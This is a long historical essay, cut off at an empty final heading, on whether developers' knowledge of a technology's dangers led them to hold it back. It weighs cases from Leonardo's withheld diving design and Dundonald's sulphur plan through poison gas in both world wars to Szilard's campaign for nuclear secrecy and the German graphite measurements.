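# Whether developers' awareness of danger has restrained dangerous technologies

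## How to tell whether fear of a technology held it back

The people who build a dangerous technology are often among the first to see what it could do. Historians, and more recently people worried about artificial intelligence, have asked whether seeing the danger makes developers hold back, and the cases point in opposite directions. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974 by Berg, Baltimore and nine other molecular biologists, asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off certain gene-splicing experiments that several laboratories were already planning. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, written in March 1940 by the Birmingham physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, warned that an atomic bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, but urged Britain to start producing one "as soon and as rapidly as possible".

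The biologists and the physicists both put their fears in writing. People can cite the biologists as evidence that fear restrains developers and the physicists as evidence that it does not. Getting further requires defining the terms and judging every case by the same method.

### Terms

A *developer* is a person or organisation that does the technical work of creating a technology, as distinct from those who order, pay for or use it. A *decision-maker* is whoever has the authority to start, stop or use the technology, often a government or a company's leadership. Frisch and Peierls were developers, and they wrote in their memorandum on the atomic bomb that they did not feel competent to discuss its strategic value. They suggested that the civilian deaths might make it unsuitable for Britain to use, but still wanted it built as a counter-threat in case Germany had one. A developer can therefore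 favour building a technology while doubting that anyone should use it, and neither opinion binds the decision-maker.

*Awareness* means a developer's belief, recorded before the decision in question, that the technology could do grave harm. Regret afterwards doesn't count. A *race* is a contest in which each side expects, rightly or wrongly, to lose something important if another finishes first. Frisch and Peierls, for example, had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the bomb, and argued from the possibility that someone had.

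*Restraint* means giving up something one could have done with a technology. The simplest form is not building it. A developer can also delay it, or build it and limit its size or use. Developers can delay alone or through a *moratorium*, an agreed halt to a stated kind of work for a fixed time or until some condition is met. One person can show restraint by resigning, though colleagues may carry on the work. Secrecy is harder to classify because a scientist who withholds a result gives up credit and may slow the spread of a weapon, but may also help their own side build it first. Frisch and Peierls, for example, asked for secrecy so that no rumour would set a German scientist thinking.

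This meaning of restraint is wider than the one some writers use. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), defined restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. Under that definition, a two-year pause is only a delay. Most of what developers have done out of fear has been temporary or partial, so the narrower definition would exclude much of the evidence.

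### The four tests

A case shows that developers' awareness of danger restrained a technology if it passes all of these:

1. The developers knew of the danger beforehand.
2. They gave something up.
3. The danger explains that decision better than anything else does.
4. The technology came later, smaller or not at all, once rivals are counted.

The two opening cases differ on the second test. Berg and colleagues conceded that their proposal would mean "postponement or possibly abandonment of certain types of scientifically worthwhile experiments", whereas Frisch and Peierls proposed giving up only publicity.

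People most often skip the fourth test, because it is about the world and not the developer's conscience. It requires a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened if the developers had not been worried. Suppose that two firms in different countries can each make a new fumigant for stored grain. The first firm has a finished plant, signed orders and plans to start selling in June. In January its chemists discover that the fumigant seeps into wells, and in March it cancels the product solely for that reason. The second firm, working from the same published chemistry, starts selling in June as it had always planned and takes over the first firm's customers. The first firm passes the first three tests but fails the fourth, because the same amount of poison reaches the same wells in the same month as if it had gone ahead.

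The fourth test depends on the date when *anyone* first has the technology. If the second firm had been a year behind, the cancellation would have kept the water clean for only one more year, however long the first firm stayed out. The first firm's decision can also change when the second firm finishes. The second firm might hurry because the market is now open, or hire the chemists the first firm no longer needs. It might also slow down if the first firm's warning frightens its chemists or its government. An estimate of the delay has to allow for these reactions, which are hard to observe. A developer in a race has to make the same estimate in advance, usually with worse information, and may conclude that stopping would achieve nothing. Game theorists have since built formal models of this reasoning.

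### Who would have gained

The second test is harder to apply than it sounds, because a technology can be very valuable to society but of little value to the people deciding whether to pursue it. In that case, their failure to pursue it is weak evidence of restraint.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran into this problem while collecting examples of resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, studied three candidates: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance with aerosols in the upper atmosphere), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which doctors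 infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine.

A technology's benefit to society can be larger than its developers' profit, so the benefit alone doesn't show how strongly they were tempted to pursue it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering would bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for an outlay of $1 billion to $10 billion. But much of the benefit of nuclear power would be better public health, which power companies can't charge for. Having vaccines two months earlier would have prevented many deaths, yet it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more, because demand was not changing that quickly. AI Impacts could not say whether the temptation in its cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and called this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation at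 all.

Some of the value was certainly obtainable. The same analysis estimates that replacing American coal with nuclear power would save tens of billions of dollars a year, and some public bodies exist to pursue gains in health. The doubt therefore weakens these cases but does not eliminate them. The second test should measure what the particular developer or decision-maker could have gained, such as a contract, a publication, a lead over a competitor, or a weapon.

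The AI Impacts cases also differ from the question here because the fear that held back the technology was mostly not the developers' own. Regulators and voters held back nuclear power, and ethics boards held back challenge trials, often against the wishes of the people who would have built the plants or run the trials. Only geoengineering comes close to a case of experts restraining their own field, and environmental groups also opposed it.

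### Rival explanations

Many technologies that people feared were never developed, for reasons that had little to do with fear. Before concluding that fear held a technology back, one has to rule out more ordinary explanations.

The technology may not have worked well enough. Maas lists the early electric car among his historical delays and says it declined after the 1900s because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and liked the idea of touring. A commenter on his essay, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, found this implausible. He pointed out that battery energy density rose roughly fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, which suggests that the earlier batteries were not good enough. Neither of them thinks that fear of danger stopped the electric car, but their disagreement shows how easily people can give a cultural explanation for what may have been an engineering problem.

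A technology may also have been held back because it cost too much or duplicated something that already did the job. Sometimes an authority above the developers ends the work, as when a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. Public pressure can force developers to stop even if they are not worried themselves. A project can also lose its purpose, for example when a weapon is being developed against an enemy that then surrenders. Maas adds treaties to these causes, along with bureaucratic infighting, which he blames for delays in India's nuclear weapons programme.

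These explanations don't always exclude fear. Maas says that both risk and cost ended the nuclear-powered aircraft, and fear sometimes raises costs. AI Impacts claims that safety oversight made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build, so a utility that declined to build one because of the cost was partly responding to other people's worry. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering object that no one has shown it to be safe, which is partly because opponents have prevented the experiments. In such cases, applying the third test means judging both what the main cause was and whose worry it was. A halt that voters imposed is a form of restraint, but it is poor evidence that developers restrain themselves.

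Political scientists use process tracing for this sort of judgement. They follow the steps of a single case and check each proposed cause against the evidence it should have left. *Process Tracing* (Bennett and Checkel, 2012) describes a classification of these tests by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing proves little. For example, a murder suspect who was out of the state on the day of the murder is innocent, but being in the state is weak evidence of guilt because many other people were there too. Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports an explanation, but failing it does not refute the explanation.

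Fear of a technology can explain why developers stopped only if they knew of the danger, which makes awareness a hoop test. Passing it settles very little, because so many developers have known and gone ahead. A smoking gun would be a dated minute in which people with a working design, enough money and a willing customer gave the danger as their reason for stopping. Such documents are rare, so investigators more often have to rule out other explanations by showing that the technology worked, that money was available and that no order to stop came from above. Bennett and Checkel stress that how sharply a piece of evidence separates the explanations matters more than how many pieces there are, so a single budget may be more useful than ten speeches about responsibility.

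### Two biases in the record

Even a careful investigator works from a record that is skewed, and in two directions.

*Paths Untaken* argues that history undercounts restraint because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. Maas observes that new weapons and failed treaties are well remembered, while a shelved proposal ends up as a footnote, if it is recorded at all. Later readers who do come across such a case tend to assume that the technology was never viable and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. To correct for this, Maas gathered candidate cases of delay, non-pursuit and abandonment, and sorted them by apparent reason. They include Edward Teller's unbuilt 10-gigaton bomb and mechanised sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. In a later comment, Maas put the list at about 160 candidates,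 many of which still needed much more analysis. He also distinguished restraint that one party decides alone from restraint that several parties coordinate or outsiders impose, and gave each case a strength rating that he called subjective.

Maas's survey is good evidence that restraint happens and that people at the time often thought the abandoned technology inevitable. It can't show how often restraint happens, because it includes only technologies people didn't pursue and doesn't count those they pursued despite being afraid. It therefore can't support his judgement that the track record is better than rational self-interest would predict. Fear of danger is also only one of his headings, and by his own account concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure drove the decision in just "a few cases". AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*,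 by contrast, investigates three cases in some depth and lists eleven more that the group considers plausible but has not examined.

The other bias inflates the count. People describe their own motives kindly, and a developer who failed or ran out of money has reason to remember stopping on moral grounds. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) had people split money with anonymous partners five times, then gave them a surprise memory test and paid them for accurate answers. Across five experiments with 3,190 participants, people tended to recall giving more than they had. The error occurred mainly among those who had given less than they had earlier called fair. Those who had given more than they called fair did not show the opposite error, which counts against the idea that everyone was just guessing from their principles. The effect disappeared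 when the experimenters dictated the choices, so that participants no longer felt responsible.

The effects were modest and the stakes were small sums in a laboratory, so the results do not show how inaccurate a physicist's memoirs might be after thirty years. The pattern is still a concern here because the people most prone to the error were those who had fallen short of their own standards, and a developer who saw the danger and carried on may well be in that position.

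Historians who interview scientists meet the same difficulty. In *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a study of recorded interviews about the genetic engineering debate of the 1970s, Leber (2025) notes that archival documents quite often conflict with interviewees' memories. He argues that the people who collected the interviews also made myths, by placing one local controversy in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at the centre of the national story.

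A developer's account of his motives can become unreliable as soon as he knows the outcome. In August 1945 the British were secretly recording ten captured German physicists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, when news came of the bombing of Hiroshima. In Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall*, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker says that the Germans had no bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn immediately replies that he doesn't believe it. A moment earlier, Paul Harteck had given a different reason, that they could never have employed 56,000 workmen. Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* calls the account that the prisoners settled on a "self-serving story". Because Weizsäcker already knew the outcome, his word can't settle the matter. Better evidence has to come from before the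 outcome, when a developer did not yet know which motive would look best.

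## Inventors and chemists before 1939

### Secrets of lone inventors

Leonardo da Vinci left one of the earliest refusals to share a weapon. In *The Notebooks of Leonardo da Vinci*, he declines to describe a method of staying under water "by reason of the evil nature of men", who would use it to sink ships with their crews aboard. The passage comes from the Codex Leicester, a notebook mostly about water, on a page that Google Arts & Culture's *Leonardo the hydraulic engineer* dates to 1506–1510. Leonardo did share another design, in which the diver breathes through a tube held above the surface by air bags or cork. He thought this one was safe, presumably because the floats would reveal an attacker.

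The source is good, but it's less clear that Leonardo gave anything up. According to the editor's footnote on From Old Books, a website that reproduces old texts, the note appears in a list of 39 "cases", most of which begin with "How", so the list looks like an outline for a book. No one knows whether the device worked. Leonardo also published almost none of his notes, including the harmless ones, so his silence about this one needs no special explanation.

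He had thought about secrecy before, for other reasons. The Leonardo scholars Vezzosi and Sabato point to a page from his youth on which he planned to send divers to sink enemy ships, capture the commanders and collect a ransom. He reminded himself to get a notarised contract for half the reward first, and wrote "Do not teach and you alone will excel". He wasn't opposed to weapons in general. The notes translated in Discovering da Vinci's *Warfare* include a ball packed with pepper and sulphur whose smell makes soldiers faint, though he took many of those entries from an earlier military treatise. He may well have changed his mind about underwater attack by 1506. Even so, he was only keeping quiet about an idea, and his silence didn't stop Cornelis Drebbel from demonstrating a submarine in the Thames about a century later.

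The evidence for the story about John Napier, the Scottish mathematician who invented logarithms, is much weaker. Napier is supposed to have tested a terrible piece of artillery and then, near death in 1617, refused to reveal it because people already had too many ways of killing each other. The story comes from Sir Thomas Urquhart, who published it in 1652 in a book that also includes an appeal for his release from prison. He had a patriotic motive too, since the book's full title, reproduced in Grub Street Project's *Ekskybalauron*, includes the phrase "a vindication of the honour of Scotland". The reviewer Denton Fox, quoted in The Universe of Discourse's *More about Sir Thomas Urquhart* (2020), thought even Urquhart's account of his own early life was unlikely to be true.

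Urquhart claimed that the machine ran on secret springs and could kill every creature more than a foot tall within a circle four miles around. No one in 1617 could have built that, but the claim was probably based on a real proposal. Molland (2004), in *Napier, John, of Merchiston*, quotes a document of 1596 in which Napier lists four inventions for war, including burning mirrors, an armoured chariot and a gun whose shot would sweep a whole area instead of flying in a straight line. Napier drew up the list to help defend the island against Spain, so the only evidence from his lifetime shows him offering weapons to his government.

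The seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle wrote that he knew of poisons, explosives and ways to counterfeit money which "my love of Mankind has oblig'd me to conceal, even from my nearest Friends". This account is first-hand, but Boyle was praising himself, and nobody else could inspect the recipes. A better-documented episode dates from 1676, when Boyle announced in the *Philosophical Transactions* that he had a mercury that grew hot when mixed with gold. He held back the recipe partly for fear of political trouble if it fell into the wrong hands, and Isaac Newton wrote to the journal's editor that he approved of his withholding it. Both men thought the mercury might lead to making gold, which it could not have done. Alchemists also guarded their recipes by habit, so fear is at best one of Boyle's reasons.

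These men lost very little by withholding their work. As far as anyone knows, Leonardo had no buyer waiting for his device and Boyle had no competitor about to publish the same recipe. An inventor in that position gives up a fee or some fame, but doesn't have to worry that an enemy will finish first. For Frisch and Peierls, by contrast, the mere possibility of a German rival was reason enough for Britain to hurry. Napier's 1596 list fits the same pattern, since he wrote it with an enemy in mind.

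### Lord Dundonald's sulphur plan

Thomas Cochrane, a British naval officer who later became Earl of Dundonald, willingly shared his idea for a chemical weapon with his own government. In 1811 he visited the sulphur works of Sicily and noticed that the fumes sank to the ground and killed plants far away. The next year he proposed to the Prince Regent that Britain burn sulphur on ships upwind of French ports to gas the defenders.

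The Prince gave the plan to a committee that included the Duke of York and two admirals. By most accounts its members thought it might work but feared that the secret would get out and an enemy would use it on Britain. Cochrane promised to keep the plan secret, and he seems to have done so through years of commanding other countries' navies.

Dundonald tried again in the 1840s. In 1847 a committee of three officers under Sir Thomas Hastings approved of his smokescreens but advised against even testing the sulphur fumes, which they considered contrary to the principles of civilised warfare. They also doubted that Britain could keep the advantage once others had seen the method. In 1854, during the Crimean War, Dundonald offered to use the fumes against the Russian fortress at Kronstadt, and the Admiralty consulted the chemist Michael Faraday. Faraday's written advice was about feasibility.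 He said that the fumes could certainly disable or kill men, but that nobody had any experience of producing them on that scale and the wind was a further problem. A popular story instead has him refusing on ethical grounds to work on chemical weapons. The committee considering the 1854 offer also rejected it.

The objections softened once the war was going badly. Dundonald had calculated that about 500 tons of sulphur and 2,000 tons of coke would clear the defences of Sevastopol, and in August 1855 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, was ready to let him try. Palmerston told his war secretary that success would save a great many British and French lives, and that if the plan failed most of the ridicule would fall on Dundonald. The city fell in September, before anyone had tried the plan.

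Decision-makers imposed this restraint over the developer's objections. The committee of 1847 gave danger and decency as its reasons, and it's fair to take those seriously. But it decided in peacetime, when Britain lost almost nothing by refusing. Palmerston's answer is probably a better guide to what a government does when it wants the weapon.

### Chlorine at Ypres

Governments tried to ban gas weapons before anyone had a practical one. At The Hague in 1899, Germany, France, Russia and others agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Britain joined in 1907. The United States refused, and its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that nobody could call such a shell inhumane when nobody had yet made one. He also couldn't see why choking sailors was worse than drowning them with a torpedo. The signatories had renounced a weapon none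 of them had, so their promise is weak evidence of how much restraint they would show once it became useful.

That happened in the winter of 1914, when the armies on the western front were dug into trenches and Germany was short of shells. Both sides were already trying out irritants. Fritz Haber, who had invented the process for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air and now ran a research institute in Berlin, suggested releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. The German dye industry had plenty of chlorine. Cylinders also let German officials argue that they had kept to the letter of the 1899 declaration, since a cylinder is not a projectile.

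Haber knew what chlorine did to lungs and chose it for that reason. He helped recruit and train the gas troops and supervised the preparations at the front. On 22 April 1915 the troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders near Ypres in Belgium and released roughly 150 tonnes of gas. French and Algerian soldiers died or fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide, but the German command had treated the attack as an experiment and had too few reserves to exploit it. Early reports put the dead at 5,000, but historians now tend to give much lower figures.

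The account of Haber's justification for using gas comes partly from the memoirs of Otto Hahn, a chemist who served in the gas unit. Hahn recalled objecting that gas breached the Hague agreement. According to Hahn, Haber replied that the French had started it and that ending the war sooner would save countless lives. Hahn had an interest in shifting responsibility to his superiors, but Haber also defended gas in public after the war, saying it was no crueller than shell splinters.

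The argument about saving lives depended on the Allies being unable to retaliate quickly, which some German commanders doubted at the time. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria warned that the enemy would copy the method and benefit more from it, because the wind in Flanders usually blows from the west. Britain did copy it, releasing about 140 tons of chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres. When one side later introduced a new gas, first phosgene and then mustard gas, the other adopted it after some months. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured more than a million, and the war lasted until November 1918.

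Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, a chemist with a doctorate from Breslau, shot herself with his service pistol on 2 May 1915, ten days after the attack. Many later accounts treat her death as a protest against his work. It may have been, but no statement of hers from the time gives that reason, any farewell letters are lost, and most of the testimony comes from people biographers interviewed decades later. Her letters from before the war show that she was already deeply unhappy in a marriage that had ended her career. Both explanations may be true, and the surviving evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

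The physicist Max Born refused to join Haber's gas work, and the chemist Hermann Staudinger criticised it from Switzerland. Neither visibly affected the programme, because Haber easily recruited others, including several future Nobel laureates. The effect of a refusal by Haber himself is harder to judge. Other German chemists were already working on irritant shells, so some form of gas warfare was likely without him, but the chlorine cloud was his idea, and his refusal might have delayed it by months.

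### Why armies left gas unused in the Second World War

In 1939 most people expected gas attacks on cities within days of war breaking out. A 1925 treaty had banned the use of gas but not its possession, and all the major powers had stocks. In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist looking for insecticides at the German company IG Farben, had made a compound so poisonous that a tiny spill left him and his assistant short of breath, with their pupils shrunk to points. The compound was tabun, the first *nerve agent*, a poison that blocks the enzyme that lets muscles relax after a nerve signal. IG Farben reported the discovery, as German law required for discoveries of military value. In 1938 Schrader's group found sarin, which is deadlier. IG Farben then built a plant in Silesia that made about 12,000 tons of tabun during the war.

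German chemists discovered nerve agent, reported it and produced thousands of tons of it, so their scruples can't explain why Germany never fired any. Hitler presided over the murder of millions of people, many of them in gas chambers, which casts doubt on the popular explanation that his own gassing in 1918 held him back.

Fear of retaliation is a more plausible reason for Hitler's decision not to use gas. In May 1943 he asked Otto Ambros, IG Farben's expert on poison gas, what the Allies had. Ambros answered that they could make far more mustard gas than Germany could, and that they probably knew about nerve agents too, because related research had been published. He was wrong about the nerve agents. Ambros gave this account after the war, in Allied custody, when he had a strong motive to claim he had dissuaded Hitler from using gas, so it needs corroboration.

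The choice of victims is some evidence that fear of retaliation limited the use of gas more than moral revulsion did. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used gas repeatedly in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Neither used it on the battlefield against Britain or the United States, which had both threatened to retaliate. If moral revulsion had been the main restraint, it should have protected the Ethiopians too.

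British records support the same conclusion. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on the beaches, even if Germany had not used gas first. In July 1944 Churchill, alarmed by the V-1 flying bombs, told his chiefs of staff to study drenching German cities with gas and called it absurd to consider morality on the subject. The chiefs advised against it because Germany would retaliate against British cities and gas would slow the Allied armies in France. Churchill gave way but complained that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

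Fear of retaliation was not the only reason for restraint. Gas suits trench warfare better than fast-moving armies, and most generals disliked it as a nuisance to their own troops. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against an American gas attack, and some American officers wanted to launch one, but the United States never did. President Roosevelt had publicly condemned gas and ruled out using it first. His personal distaste probably mattered, but he was a decision-maker, not one of the people who made the gas.

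### Gas and the four tests

The developers of poison gas clearly knew it was dangerous, since its danger was what made it useful as a weapon. Yet Haber, Schrader and their Allied counterparts gave up nothing because of that knowledge, and the few who refused to work on gas were easy to replace.

The governments of the Second World War do better, since they gave up using a weapon they had paid for. They meet the third test less clearly, because the danger that explains their decision was mostly to their own cities and soldiers rather than to other people. This kind of restraint also requires each side to have the weapon, or to believe that the other side has it, so it gives everyone a reason to build more.

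On the fourth test, the effect was large, since far fewer soldiers died of gas in the Second World War than in the First. But the development of the technology was neither delayed nor reduced. After 1945 the Soviet Union took equipment from the German nerve agent plants, and Britain and the United States started their own work on sarin.

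## Nuclear secrecy and the German project, 1939–1942

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two and releasing energy, a process they called *fission*. A single fission releases far too little energy to matter, but if each one released two or more neutrons that split further nuclei, the number of fissions could double repeatedly in a *chain reaction*. Such a reaction could be controlled to run a power station or made explosive in a bomb. In January 1939 nobody had yet shown that fission released neutrons, so physicists first had to look for them and count them.

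### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions for longer than anyone. He thought of the idea in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one, and persuaded the British government to keep his patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected him of wanting money from the patent, and disliked secrecy in any case. They were right that the mechanisms he was then considering would not work.

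By 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he took his concern to Enrico Fermi, who had fled Fascist Italy for Columbia University. Fermi's response to the idea of keeping fission work secret was "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and take precautions. On 2 February Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris group was likely to look for neutrons from fission. He wrote only that a cable might follow if the physicists in New York agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot himself, mentioned that every nuclear laboratory was probably studying fission, and said nothing about secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that it had found the neutrons.

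The Columbia physicists found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

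Szilard's friends quickly spread the proposal. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Joliot's colleague Hans Halban. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was possible, but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back results. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed.

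Joliot cabled back that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work on 24 February. Szilard replied that the Carnegie physicists had seen only a harmless side effect. Joliot answered that he would publish, and on 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough for a chain reaction.

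The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes Joliot's refusal to stop publishing to one letter in the *Physical Review*, which had reached the journal before all the Americans joined the agreement. Weart, who used Joliot's papers and interviews with his collaborator Lew Kowarski, adds other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and feared losing the money to develop it if someone else published first. The French were therefore in a race too, though for credit and funding. They also thought copies of the manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

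The April paper prompted physicists to alert their governments. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, Georg Joos wrote to the German education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), German officials were holding a secret meeting on fission by 29 April.

Weart says that the campaign nearly succeeded, but success would probably have caused a delay of months rather than years. Hahn had already published the discovery of fission, and Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. The best argument that the delay would have been longer is that only Paris and Columbia were then doing the crucial experiment, which needed a powerful source of radioactivity and considerable ingenuity.

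### The letter to Roosevelt

After failing to keep the information from Germany, Szilard tried to make sure Germany would not be first to use it. In July 1939 he and Eugene Wigner consulted Albert Einstein, and on 2 August Einstein signed a letter Szilard had written to President Franklin Roosevelt. In it Einstein warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and asked the government to keep in touch with the physicists and help them find money. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, brought him the letter in October.

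Fear that Hitler would get the bomb first led Szilard to ask for both secrecy in March and a government programme in August. He recognised the danger before any other developer in this history, and that awareness made him speed up the work. He later petitioned against using the bomb on Japan.

Einstein's letter to Roosevelt did little to speed up American uranium research. Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the Bureau of Standards, and the Army and Navy gave it $6,000 in February 1940. Smyth puts the total for approved uranium projects at about $300,000 by November 1941, when a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. A bigger push came from Britain, where the Frisch–Peierls memorandum had led to the official MAUD committee. In July 1941 the committee reported that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb. According to Ord, Briggs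 filed the report away, and his scientists did not see it until Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied.

### How American journals came to hold papers back

Szilard had hoped that Briggs's committee would also organise secrecy. At a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary, but the government would do nothing.

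In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it until further notice. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student of Fermi's, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard understood that this could hurt a young scientist's career, and he told Briggs that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves should get some compensation for not publishing, perhaps an addition to their salaries.

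In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper in which he predicted that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would turn into a new element in a reactor, and that this element could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the same process without seeing its connection with fission.

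Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already started writing to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee. The committee would pass sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and publish them later with their original dates. The editors agreed. As France was falling to the German army, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

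This was voluntary restraint by developers, and their fear of a German bomb best explains it. They gave up fairly little, however. Breit's plan protected their claims to priority, and the *Physical Review* printed many of the papers after the war, including those on the discovery of plutonium, as APS News (2024) recounts. No one stopped doing research. The committee only restricted who could read about it, so the fourth test depends on whether secrecy slowed anyone other than the Americans.

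### The graphite measurements

The best candidate is a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that slow neutrons split easily, and fission releases fast neutrons. A natural-uranium reactor therefore needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two main choices were graphite, a form of carbon that factories already made by the ton, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce. Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons as an area, in millibarns, and a good moderator has a low value.

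In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption cross-section at about 3 millibarns. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group and had decided against secrecy in 1939, now asked Fermi to keep the result quiet, and Fermi did. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite from the German company Siemens and calculated a cross-section for carbon of about 7.5 millibarns, give or take one. Their colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker had worked out that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8 millibarns. Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable, and the German project came to rely on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart argued that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

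The graphite Bothe tested was contaminated with boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million spoil graphite. The usual account is that the Germans gave up graphite because of Bothe's mistake. Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, said in 1967 that Bothe had left air between the graphite blocks. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject that explanation in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They simulated the experiment and found that even 1 per cent of air would have more than doubled the absorption, which doesn't fit Bothe's data.

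Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning some of the graphite, measuring how much the ash absorbed, and subtracting that. But much of the boron escapes as vapour when graphite burns, so he attributed to the carbon neutron absorption that was due to the boron. Fermi tested ash in the same month and found less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard guessed that the boron had boiled off, but Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon company who had measured the boron in the unburnt graphite, thought this unlikely. Both teams also used the same wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi's figure of 3 was close to the truth, but Park and colleagues think he almost certainly reached it through experimental errors. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

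Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen did report the boron in April 1941, and an Army review dated 28 February 1942 acknowledged it but called purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Park and colleagues therefore regard the decision to drop graphite as a reasonable response to shortages. The best graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, but Siemens had lost its American supply in January 1940, and German steelmakers were desperate for coke of any kind. The Americans had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. They gave graphite the highest priority in war production, and Fermi's reactor in Chicago reached a chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

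The argument about shortages is persuasive, but it doesn't mean the secrecy was worthless. If Bothe had read that carbon absorbed only 3 millibarns, he would have had a strong reason to suspect his sample, and someone might have followed up Hanle's discovery sooner. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, but the Americans ordered 250 tons. In 1980 a former student of Bothe's calculated how large a reactor made from the Siemens graphite would have had to be, and Park and colleagues consider that size impractical. Keeping Fermi's number secret probably denied the Germans a chance to reconsider graphite, but it is much less likely to have kept them from building a working reactor.

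### Flerov and the missing papers

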